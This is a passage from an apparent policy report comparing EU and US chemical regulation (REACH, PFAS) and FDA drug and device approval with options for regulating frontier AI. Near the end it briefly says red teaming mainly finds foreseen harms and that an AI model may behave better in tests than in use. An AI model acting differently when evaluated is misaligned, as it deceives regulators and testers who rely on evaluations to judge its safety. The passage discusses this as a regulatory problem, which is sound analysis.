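The Commission had also announced in October 2020 that it would revise REACH itself, to improve companies' dossiers, simplify authorisation and restriction, and make importers comply. It repeatedly postponed the proposal. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission wouldn't propose a revision.

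The Commission plans instead to amend REACH's technical annexes, which it can do with a committee of national officials and without putting a new law to Parliament. Through the annexes it could, for example, ask for more data on chemicals made in small amounts, but it can't redesign authorisation or make companies register polymers, the main ingredient of plastics. The Commission has also promised stricter enforcement against imports. In June the Council's presidency asked ministers whether that would need new legislation.

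Chemical companies welcomed the decision. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the German industry association VCI said companies need less bureaucracy and more trust in innovation. Companies have been struggling with energy costs and foreign competition, and they say they can't plan investments while the rules may change.

The inspection results support part of their complaint, since European companies that pay for tests have to compete with importers that sell unregistered chemicals. But this is mostly an argument for enforcing REACH at the border, which was one purpose of the revision they opposed. ECHA's estimate gives little support to the idea that restrictions do more harm than good. Industry has a stronger case about registration, because the official estimates of its benefits are old and speculative.

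Environmental groups object that the system is too slow. HEJSupport's *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action* argues that delays to planned restrictions leave people exposed for longer than necessary. The NMP case and the pace of two or three restrictions a year support the complaint, even if REACH has done better than its American counterpart. The workload of ECHA's two committees is still growing, according to European Outdoor Group's *ECHA*, a trade body's summary of the agency's latest report. Campaigners also blame lobbying. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, of 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, against 14 with civil society. The count measures access to the Commission and doesn't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

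Changes to the annexes could speed up some of the paperwork, but authorities will still have to justify each restriction. They could save time by restricting a whole family of chemicals at once, as several countries have proposed for PFAS.

The EU has meanwhile been loosening a related law on how companies classify and label chemicals. On 19 November 2026, ministers approved simpler rules and postponed the start of an earlier set of labelling changes from 2028 to 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026).

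## PFAS: one family of chemicals under many regulators

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are synthetic chemicals that contain carbon-fluorine bonds. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* describes these bonds as among the strongest in organic chemistry. They make PFAS break down extremely slowly, so people call them "forever chemicals". PFAS also resist heat, water and grease. Since the 1940s, companies have put them in raincoats, non-stick pans, food packaging, firefighting foam, electronics and some pesticides. According to the European Court of Auditors (2026) in *Special report 31/2026*, there are about 10,000 PFAS, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them.

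Researchers have linked some PFAS to cancer, reduced fertility and weaker responses to vaccines. Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'*, cites an estimate that they cost European health systems €52 billion to €84 billion a year. Nobody has studied most PFAS closely.

PFAS are hard to regulate, whether one regulator covers all chemicals or each sector has its own. Suppose a woman drinks tap water polluted by firefighting foam from a nearby airbase, eats popcorn from a grease-proof bag and sits on a stain-resistant sofa. Each exposure may be small, but PFAS from all three can build up in her body. The regulators of water, packaging and furniture each consider only one source. A general chemicals regulator can consider all three, but it has thousands of related substances to assess, and a company barred from using one can often switch to another.

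### What the manufacturers knew

Two American companies, 3M and DuPont, dominated the early industry. 3M made PFOS and related chemicals for stain repellents and firefighting foam. It also made PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon.

In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that some PFAS enlarged the livers of rats. In 1981 the company learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her foetus, and during the 1980s it found PFOA in drinking water near its plant in West Virginia. TSCA already required companies to report evidence of substantial risk, but the EPA learned of these findings only in 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died. DuPont settled the EPA's case in 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting liability.

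University researchers told 3M in 1975 that they had found a fluorine compound in samples from blood banks. 3M notified the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was widespread in the public's blood, and announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical.

Some of the best evidence on health also came from litigation. Under a settlement with people living near the West Virginia plant, DuPont paid for three epidemiologists to study a community of about 69,000. By 2012 they had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

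### The American response, regulator by regulator

The table counts the delay from 1998, when 3M notified the EPA. Counted from DuPont's finding in 1981, each delay is 17 years longer.

| Area | Who acted | First major step | Years after 1998 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals | EPA, under TSCA | 2002: companies must notify the EPA before resuming most uses of PFOS and its relatives | 4 | A 2023 rule requires makers and importers to report on PFAS they have handled since 2011; the EPA has repeatedly postponed it |
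| Food packaging | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 2016: withdrew approval for three kinds of grease-proofing PFAS | 18 | In 2025 the FDA declared 35 more approvals ineffective, after companies had stopped selling the products |
| Consumer products | States | 2018: Washington passed bans covering food packaging and some foam | 20 | Minnesota banned PFAS in 11 product categories from 2025; Maine's ban on cookware, cosmetics and other goods began in January 2026 |
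| Military foam | Congress | 2019: told the Defense Department to stop using PFAS foam by October 2024 | 21 | The law allowed extensions until October 2026 |
| Pesticides | EPA's pesticide office | 2022: removed 12 PFAS from its list of permitted inactive ingredients | 24 | In November 2025 the EPA approved new active ingredients that many scientists count as PFAS |
| Drinking water | EPA, under the Safe Drinking Water Act | 2024: set the first binding national limits | 26 | In May 2025 the EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, delay them to 2031 and withdraw the others |

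The earliest step did little by itself, because 3M was already leaving the market. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight companies to phase out PFOA voluntarily by 2015. Together these withdrawals had a large effect, and the average level of PFOS in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% between 1999 and 2018, according to federal health surveys. Regulators can achieve a lot without a ban by getting a few manufacturers to stop production.

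DuPont replaced PFOA with a related chemical called GenX. The EPA reviewed GenX as a new chemical in 2009 and let production go ahead if the company captured nearly all its releases. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned from their local newspaper that GenX was in the river that supplied their drinking water. Much of it was a by-product of another process at the factory, a source that the EPA's review had missed and its conditions didn't cover.

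Some gaps between regulators were very specific. In 2020 campaigners found PFAS in a mosquito spray, and the EPA traced them to plastic containers that the company Inhance had treated with fluorine. TSCA excludes pesticides but can cover how companies make pesticide containers. In December 2023 the EPA used TSCA to order Inhance to stop producing PFAS during this treatment. Three months later the Fifth Circuit, the court that had rejected the asbestos ban, cancelled the orders. The EPA had relied on its power over a "significant new use", and the court held that a decades-old process did not qualify.

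Federal aviation rules required civil airports to keep firefighting foam that met a military specification, and until 2023 only foam containing PFAS could meet it. One part of the government was therefore requiring a product while another was trying to deal with the pollution it caused.

Regulators have dealt with PFAS in drinking water mainly at the end of the chain. The EPA's 2024 limit of 4 nanograms per litre for PFOA binds water companies, which didn't make the chemical and can only filter it out. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion towards testing and treatment, but only after they sued. The 2024 rule also directly addressed exposures that add up, by setting a combined limit for mixtures of four other PFAS, but that limit is among the parts the EPA said it would withdraw.

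Regulators define PFAS differently. The EPA's chemicals office generally counts substances with at least two fluorinated carbon atoms, while the European proposal counts those with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom. Many pesticides meet only the European definition.

### Europe regulates one relative after another

The EU first restricted a PFAS, PFOS, in 2006, eight years after 3M's notification. Its restriction on PFOA took effect in 2020. By then many companies had switched to PFAS with shorter carbon chains, which break down into PFHxA, a substance the EU restricted in 2024. The limits for consumer goods began to apply in October 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *PFAS restrictions in footwear, clothing and cosmetics come into force in EU*). The EU has also added a subgroup of acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms to its list of persistent pollutants (Générations Futures, *les PFCA à chaîne longue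 (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants*, 2026).

The European Court of Auditors found that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average, and that companies often replace a banned one with another PFAS already on the market. The auditors also concluded that REACH's principle of "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for PFAS. B.T.'s *Rapport* (2026), a Danish news report on the audit, adds that companies haven't registered most PFAS under EU chemicals law. REACH's exemption for polymers, such as Teflon, and its threshold of one tonne a year probably explain much of this.

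Enforcement was also uneven. A third of the 27 member states told the auditors that they had made no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. The auditors didn't examine what restrictions would cost the economy, so we can't tell from their report whether the EU should have acted faster on every use.

Europe has sector rules alongside REACH. Since August 2026, a packaging law has restricted PFAS in packaging that touches food (Houba, 2026, *EU packaging regulation enters into force*). The European Food Safety Authority set a safe weekly intake for four PFAS combined in 2020, and the EU later limited them in certain foods. Since January 2026, EU drinking water rules have capped the sum of 20 PFAS at 100 nanograms per litre, unless a country chooses to limit total PFAS instead.

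A combined limit catches small amounts of different PFAS that add up, but it can be loose for the most harmful chemicals in the group. Water with 50 nanograms of PFOA per litre and no other PFAS would meet the European cap but have more than 12 times the American limit. According to the auditors, a third of member states apply their own extra limits.

### The proposal to restrict the whole family

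In January 2023 the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed to stop replacing one PFAS with another by restricting them all. Their proposal covers making PFAS, selling them and using them in any sector, with exemptions. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations* calls it the most comprehensive restriction ever proposed under REACH and puts the number of substances at around 14,000. (Counts vary with the definition and the list.)

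The authorities argued that persistence justifies treating all PFAS as one group. If people keep releasing a chemical that barely breaks down, the amount in the environment keeps rising, and by the time researchers have proved that it is toxic, nobody can remove it. Under this argument, a regulator doesn't have to show that each of 10,000 substances causes disease. Manufacturers object that PFAS differ greatly. Teflon's large molecules, for example, don't easily enter cells, so they may pose little danger to someone using a pan. But making and disposing of such plastics can release smaller PFAS, so the authorities looked at the whole life cycle.

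As first drafted, the ban would have started 18 months after the law took effect, with a further 5 or 12 years for uses without good alternatives. Even this proposal, the broadest for chemicals, exempted the active ingredients of pesticides and medicines without a time limit because other laws regulate them. In 2025 the five authorities also put forward options for letting some industries, including semiconductor manufacturing, keep using PFAS if they controlled emissions.

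ECHA received more than 5,600 comments on the original proposal. De la Flor Tejero (2026), in *ECHAs update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, explains how its two committees dealt with it:

- **Risk.** The Committee for Risk Assessment adopted its opinion on 2 March 2026. It confirmed the hazards and found that existing measures don't control emissions well enough. It wants exempt users to monitor their PFAS under site plans, report on them and tell customers how to use and dispose of products safely.
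- **Costs and benefits.** The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis agreed a draft on 10 March. It supported a ban with exemptions for particular uses, but couldn't conclude whether the extra duties on exempt users were proportionate, and it doubted that authorities could easily enforce them.

The committees evaluated 14 sectors in detail. They did not do so for eight others, including printing, machinery, explosives and military uses, which the five authorities had added in response to comments. The socio-economic committee's draft proposed exempting everything in those eight sectors until someone evaluates them. The committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the process formally began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

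The EU still has no EU-wide ban on PFAS as a family. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is due in early 2027. In June the Commission was considering a ban in consumer products and a phase-out in industry where alternatives exist, as Pitsilloudis (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency.

The auditors found that nobody has started another EU-level PFAS restriction since 2023, presumably because the broad proposal was supposed to make one unnecessary. Some countries are no longer waiting for the EU. Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing 'forever chemicals' sooner than EU* (2026) describes Sweden's plan for its own ban in everyday products. The EU did finish one narrower measure that was already under way, a 2025 restriction on all PFAS in firefighting foam.

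### Structure, secrecy and the burden of proof

In the United States, water, food and military authorities had separate duties and timetables, and none was responsible for the total amount of PFAS in a person's body. The EPA handled industrial chemicals, pesticides and drinking water, but it acted on PFAS in these three areas 4, 24 and 26 years, respectively, after 3M's notification. Putting several regulators in one agency isn't enough to solve this problem if each office works under a different statute and nobody has to combine their findings.

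The EU's general law could apply to nearly every industrial use, and the five countries could use it to propose a single rule. Exemptions from registration left gaps in its coverage too. Its procedures were also designed for one substance or a small group, and worked poorly for a proposal that covered most of the economy.

DuPont's silence about the 1981 finding is a separate failure. TSCA already applied to DuPont, and merging all the American regulators wouldn't have revealed what was in the company's files. The EPA didn't find out for twenty years, and the penalty was small for a company of DuPont's size. A duty to disclose is weak if the regulator can't check for missing evidence and the fine is less than the product earns.

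After 1998, the EPA turned to voluntary agreements because the old TSCA put the burden of proof on the agency. Secrecy doesn't explain this choice, since the EPA already knew that PFOS was in the public's blood. Under the proposed European restriction, authorities have to justify action against the whole PFAS family, and industries then have to show why their use needs an exemption. This keeps companies from easily switching to another PFAS, but it also produces thousands of submissions for the committees to read.

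### How far the case applies to frontier AI

The closest similarity between PFAS and AI is that a few chemical companies supplied many industries, much as a few developers supply models to banks, hospitals and software firms. It was cheaper to keep PFOA out of a river than to filter it from every town's water, and a developer can likewise often fix a flaw in a model more easily than each of its customers can. The company that trained a model also tends to hold the evidence about the model's dangers.

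Substitution is also a problem for AI regulation. If a regulator restricted one named model, customers could move to its successor within months, so a rule has to cover a class of models. That class is harder to define than PFAS, which share a chemical bond that makes them or their breakdown products persist. Models trained with similar amounts of computing power share no such property that makes them dangerous, and a smaller model may be better at writing attack code than a larger one.

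AI models don't persist the way PFAS do in the environment. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall PFAS from groundwater. Models with public weights (the learned numbers that make them work) are more like PFAS, because the developer can't retrieve downloaded copies. Still, these copies don't accumulate in people's bodies, and users may abandon them when better models appear.

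AI also changes faster than PFAS do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about six weeks before the five countries submitted their PFAS proposal. The EU is still deciding on the proposal, and developers have since released several generations of models. Every year of delay on PFAS adds to pollution that will last for decades. An AI regulator that took five years to evaluate a frontier model would probably finish after most customers had stopped using it.

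## Approval of drugs and medical devices

Companies can sell most chemicals under REACH without a regulator's approval. Medicines face a stricter rule, premarket approval, under which a company may not sell a new product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and agreed. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes this as combining the power to require tests with the power to veto the product after seeing the results. The veto gives companies a strong reason to run the tests properly, because a company that skips a required trial cannot sell the drug.

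The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies both powers to new drugs and to the riskiest medical devices. Most devices reach the market by an easier route, and some health products need no approval.

### How a new drug gets approved

Suppose a company finds a molecule that might prevent epileptic seizures. It tests the molecule in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing it on people. Trials can begin 30 days later if the agency doesn't object and an ethics board agrees. They usually have three phases, whose typical sizes come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop:

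- **Phase 1** involves fewer than 100 people, lasts several months and looks for a safe dose.
- **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years and examines side effects and whether the drug works.
- **Phase 3** involves up to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years and examines the same questions with more precision.

In Phase 3, the company would randomly assign patients to the new drug or a placebo and count everyone's seizures. The number of seizures a month is the trial's "endpoint", the measure used to judge whether the drug works. The company agrees on this endpoint with the FDA beforehand, so it can't switch to a more favorable one afterwards.

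The company then applies for approval. FDA staff review the trial data, sometimes inspect the company's records and sites, and may consult outside experts. They weigh the drug's risks against its benefits for a particular disease. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, an FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, would have been on sale if it had cured leukaemia. In 2006 the FDA approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy.

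Approval covers the uses on the drug's label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, although the company generally can't promote them. The FDA can later require more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug, but companies are slow to do the extra research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies.

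### The disasters behind the laws

The first federal drug law, from 1906, let the government act against adulterated or mislabelled medicines only after they were on sale. In 1937 a company dissolved an early antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the product only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as chemical companies later could under TSCA.

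Thalidomide led to the 1962 law. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the American market because she thought the tests inadequate. In other countries, thousands of children were born with deformities. But Seidman reports that the company had already distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 American doctors, who didn't have to tell patients the drug was experimental. Ten deformed babies were born to American women who had taken these tablets in early pregnancy. The 1962 law gave the FDA control over human trials, ended automatic approval and required "substantial evidence" that a drug works.

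Applications became much longer. One drug company, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for another in 1958, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

Medical devices still needed no approval in the early 1970s, when the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, caused serious infections, infertility and several deaths. Congress responded in 1976, the same year it passed TSCA. As with chemicals, thousands of products were already on the market. Congress let most of them stay and let companies sell new devices that were similar enough to the old ones.

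### Three routes for devices

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review. Powered wheelchairs are in class II, and implanted pacemakers are in class III. A device that needs review usually takes one of three routes.

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial |
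| 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law | Class II | "Substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given general rules and any special ones the FDA writes for it |

For full approval, a pacemaker company would get permission for a trial, run it, and submit the results along with details of how it makes the device. The FDA inspects the factory before deciding. Later changes to the pacemaker need a supplement to the approval, which often requires much less evidence. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that found a median device can collect dozens of supplements. After these changes, the device may be very different from the one in the trial.

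To get clearance, a wheelchair company picks a predicate and compares its own product's intended use and technology with the predicate's. The company often needs to run only laboratory tests. Clearance is by far the most common of the three routes in the table. Dubin and colleagues counted 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2017, and 310 that it fully approved.

The De Novo route exists because a new low-risk device would otherwise need full approval just for lacking a predicate. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist having to interpret them. The company had tested it on about 900 patients, and it correctly identified roughly 87% of those with the condition and 90% of those without. Similar products can now use IDx-DR as their predicate.

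A series of small changes can produce a device very different from the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how each new product may use slightly different materials or treat a different part of the body, and lists failures that such changes helped to cause, including those of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes. The predicate may also be faulty. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a finding that 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate that was under recall at the time.

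Nearly all medical devices that contain AI have reached the market through clearance, often with little or no testing on patients, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a later project that used the same data, reports that devices without clinical validation had significantly more recalls.

### Dangerous devices that got through

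A regulator can mistakenly let a dangerous product onto the market or keep a useful one off it. Recalls give some evidence of the first mistake. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, looked at 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 for faults that could cause serious injury or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices because they were similar to ones already on the market and fully approved 21, and eight had been exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the approval process needed reform.

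The 80 dangerous recalls of cleared devices should be compared with the number of cleared devices on sale. In Dubin and colleagues' later sample, 99% of new devices were cleared rather than fully approved, so a 71% share of the dangerous recalls would be lower than expected. Dubin and colleagues followed each device over time and found that fully approved devices were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as cleared ones, and 7.3 times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind.

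A faulty pacemaker is more likely to kill someone than a faulty wheelchair, and the FDA also watches devices with full approval more closely after sale, so that finding doesn't mean clinical trials make devices more dangerous. Neither study compared similar devices that took different routes to market, which would be necessary to measure what full approval achieves.

The evidence that some devices took the wrong route is better. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* points out that 13 of Zuckerman's 80 cleared devices were in class III, which is supposed to need full approval. It also cites GAO's finding that the FDA cleared 228 class III submissions by similarity between 2003 and 2007. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended phasing out clearance in 2011, but the FDA kept it.

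### Useful drugs kept out

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the second kind of mistake in 1973. He modelled how the number of new drugs had followed demand from 1948 to 1962, and used the model to predict how many would have appeared without the 1962 law. He estimated that the law had cut the number of new compounds from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

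The law was supposed to keep out drugs that don't work. Peltzman reasoned that if there had been many of these, their sales should have fallen as doctors learned that they were ineffective. Sales mostly held up, so he concluded that the problem had been small. Seidman reports the resulting estimates. Consumers saved about $100 million a year on useless drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because competition was weaker. The net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on prescriptions.

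The FDA first replied that the number of important new drugs hadn't fallen. It later accepted that innovation had declined, but said that researchers were running out of easy discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found little support for the first reply. Compounds introduced in 1957–61 accounted for a fifth of all prescription drug sales at the end of that period. Ten years later, the equivalent share was 5.5%, so the decline wasn't limited to drugs that few people wanted.

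Grabowski and colleagues also criticised Peltzman for attributing the whole gap between the forecast and the outcome to the law. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law, and better science was making safety tests more expensive. Peltzman had a partial answer to the idea that discoveries were declining everywhere, since the number of new drugs fell by 54% in the United States relative to Britain.

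Steady sales are also poor evidence that a drug works. Seidman explains that doctors seldom learn much from their own patients without a controlled experiment, and rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. The 1962 law required the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had let through since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective, while the expert ratings Peltzman used put the share below 10%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the FDA counted many combinations and versions of older drugs, but they suggest that Peltzman underestimated the benefit of requiring proof that drugs work.

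The law probably reduced the supply of new drugs, though by less than Peltzman thought, and nobody has shown convincingly whether patients lost overall. Some of the harm comes from slow review, which a government can speed up without lowering its standards. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting performance goals. Mulligan cites research finding that patients gained a good deal from the faster decisions that followed, with minimal loss of safety.

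### Products just outside the rules

Patients who can't get an approved treatment may instead use a product the FDA doesn't review, and Mulligan argues that any estimate of the cost of drug regulation has to include this substitution. Under US law, a product can avoid the approval requirement because of what its seller claims about it or where it is made.

#### Dietary supplements

A company that sells fish oil to treat very high levels of fat in the blood needs FDA approval, and several companies have obtained it. Because a 1994 law treats dietary supplements as a kind of food, another company can sell fish oil capsules to "support heart health" without approval, as long as it doesn't claim that they treat a disease. To ban a supplement as unsafe, the FDA has to prove that it presents an unreasonable risk, so the burden of proof is much the same as it was for asbestos.

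Ephedra, a herbal stimulant in diet pills, shows how slow regulation can be. The FDA proposed limits on it in 1997, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths, but its ban took effect only in 2004. One maker, Metabolife, had received more than 14,000 health complaints. Congress did not require supplement makers to report even serious complaints to the FDA until 2006.

#### Compounding pharmacies

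Pharmacists have always mixed medicines for individual patients, for instance by leaving out an ingredient that a patient is allergic to. Running a trial for each mixture would make no sense, and the states traditionally supervised this work. But some pharmacies grew into large-scale manufacturers. In 2012 the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts shipped contaminated steroid injections to clinics across the country. More than 750 people developed fungal meningitis or other infections, and over 60 died.

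Both the FDA and the state had known of earlier problems at the company. The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but its authority over pharmacies was unclear, partly because of conflicting court rulings on a 1997 law. The case involved both a coverage gap and an enforcement gap. In 2013 Congress created a category for large compounders, which must follow manufacturing standards and accept FDA inspections but don't need approval for each drug. Registration is voluntary, although pharmacies that don't register are supposed to supply only patients with a prescription.

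#### Laboratory-developed tests

If a company sells hospitals a kit that tests blood for cancer, the FDA regulates the kit as a medical device. A laboratory that designs its own test and analyses the samples itself has mostly avoided FDA review. The federal agency that runs Medicare checks the quality of laboratories' work, but not whether a test result is relevant to the patient's health. Theranos avoided FDA review in this way for many of the blood tests it sold to the public, before journalists and inspectors exposed them as unreliable.

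The FDA had always maintained that these tests were devices, but had chosen not to enforce the rules for most of them. In May 2024 it issued a regulation to phase in enforcement over four years. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025, holding that laboratory testing is a professional service and not a device. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on deference had left the Texas court free to reject the FDA's reading of the statute. The FDA didn't appeal and formally withdrew the regulation in September 2025.

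### Products that are both drug and device

Some products fall under the rules for both drugs and medical devices. For example, a drug-coated stent is a metal tube that holds an artery open and slowly releases a medicine to stop the artery from narrowing again. An asthma inhaler delivers a drug, but patients get the wrong dose if the mechanism jams.

The FDA assigns each of these products to one of its centres based on the product's "primary mode of action", the part that contributes most to the intended effect. The stent works mainly by holding the artery open, so the device centre leads. The drug centre leads on the inhaler. The lead centre consults the other, and the company normally deals with one team. If it isn't clear which part matters most, the FDA looks at which centre has handled similar products, and then at which has the most expertise in the main safety questions. A company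 can ask for a decision, and gets the centre it prefers if the FDA doesn't answer within 60 days.

This is a sensible way to share responsibility for a product among specialists, and it is easier when they all work for one agency. It also depends on the product having an intended effect, and a frontier model that screens loans, drafts discharge summaries and writes software has no primary mode of action.

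### Europe's private certifiers

European regulators approve new medicines in much the same way as the FDA, but they leave the routine assessment of medical devices to certification bodies, which are usually private companies. The manufacturer of any but the simplest device hires one of these bodies to check its documents and factory. National authorities decide which bodies are fit to do this.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed how certification of medical devices could fail. For years it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and around 300,000 women worldwide received them. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, but it announced its inspections in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. French authorities stopped sales in March 2010 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The FDA had inspected PIP's factory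 ten years earlier and sent the company a warning letter about another type of implant, but this didn't lead European authorities to find the fraud.

In 2017 the EU passed a stricter regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Certifiers now have to make unannounced visits, and manufacturers need better clinical evidence. The law also made companies get new certificates for devices already on sale, a requirement Congress had avoided in 1976.

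The certifiers couldn't keep up with applications. They had to requalify under the new law, and only about 20 had done so when it took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, and more than 20,000 old certificates were still due to expire. Doctors warned that they would lose specialised products, such as heart devices for small children, because manufacturers wouldn't pay to recertify products they sold in tiny numbers. In 2023 the EU extended the recertification deadlines to 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for most others.

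In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader revision. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and certifiers would instead review devices periodically. Companies could get innovative devices and those for rare conditions certified more easily, and the European Medicines Agency would do more to coordinate the system. The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to devices.

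PIP committed fraud, and a certifier that had inspected its storeroom might have caught it without any new clinical trials. The 2017 law addressed weak inspection and several other problems at once, before there were enough qualified people to do the work. An AI law that relied on outside auditors could easily face the same shortage, since few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model.

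### Proposals for an FDA-style approval of AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of AI before companies deployed it on a large scale. *Safe before sale* has one of the most detailed versions. Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and proposed checks at several stages:

1. A developer tells the regulator before it begins a large training run, and documents the model's data and abilities.
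2. Before release, the developer has to convince the regulator that the model is safe enough, with evidence that includes independent audits.
3. Existing regulators review risky uses in their own fields. A health regulator, for instance, would examine a hospital tool built on the model.
4. After release, developers and deployers report incidents, and must restrict or withdraw a model that proves harmful.

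The second stage is horizontal and the third is sectoral. Stein and Dunlop propose starting with light approval requirements and tightening them as the regulator learns what to ask for. They note that the FDA had about 18,000 staff and a budget of $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from industry fees, and they want similar funding for an AI regulator.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, thinks approval would work best for particular applications. It doubts that anyone could list the possible harms of the underlying model in advance, and suggests looking at how regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. Stein and Dunlop accept that some risks appear only in use, but argue that if regulators wait until a company seeks approval for an application, a dangerous ability may already have spread to thousands of products. A criminal with hacking software will never seek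 approval, so only a check on the model itself could prevent that harm, if somebody can devise a good test.

### An epilepsy drug and a frontier model

An epilepsy drug has a stated use and an endpoint that doctors can count, so the FDA can decide that a small risk of liver damage is acceptable for people whose seizures nothing else controls. A frontier model has no stated use or single endpoint. The same model may help a hospital, cause a loan applicant to be refused a mortgage and make a hacker more productive, and no trial can combine these effects into one benefit and one risk.

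Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators have decades of data on how medicines damage the liver, and well-tested statistical methods for estimating the risk. AI developers often rely on "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but this mainly finds harms that someone has already thought of. Banks' stress tests had the same weakness before the 2008 financial crisis, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model, unlike a molecule, may also behave better in tests than in use.

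A drug that fails its trials is not sold and so does not harm the public, but a thief could copy and use an AI model before its release. Approval before sale may therefore come too late for AI, and the regulator might also need authority over training and security. After a drug goes on sale, prescribing doctors and insurers help to police its use, but a company that adapts a downloaded model has no equivalent supervision. Intended use is a weak basis for controlling AI even within medicine, as chatbots that give medical advice already show.

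Other conditions are more favourable. Only a few companies train frontier models, and cloud providers can often detect the training. Like drug companies, developers would need approval for a steady stream of new products, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

Opponents worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a commentator's newsletter, says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas AI models often last 10 to 15 months. It also says that the FDA gets blamed for harmful drugs but not for the patients who die waiting for good ones. The point about blame is serious, and Peltzman's work supports it. The comparison of timescales is weaker, because most of those years are spent on research and human trials, and testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far less time. But some harms, such as a chatbot's effect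 on teenagers over several years, would need trials as slow as those for drugs.

#### A narrower kind of approval

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by requiring a developer to show, before release, only that its model and safeguards wouldn't give serious help with a short list of severe harms, such as biological weapons or attacks on power stations. This would resemble the 1938 drug law, which required evidence only of safety, more than the 1962 law. Sector regulators could then assess whether a product works. The hospital, for example, can measure whether the model's discharge summaries contain fewer errors than those its doctors write. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA model* argues that AI policy has paid too little attention to whether products work.

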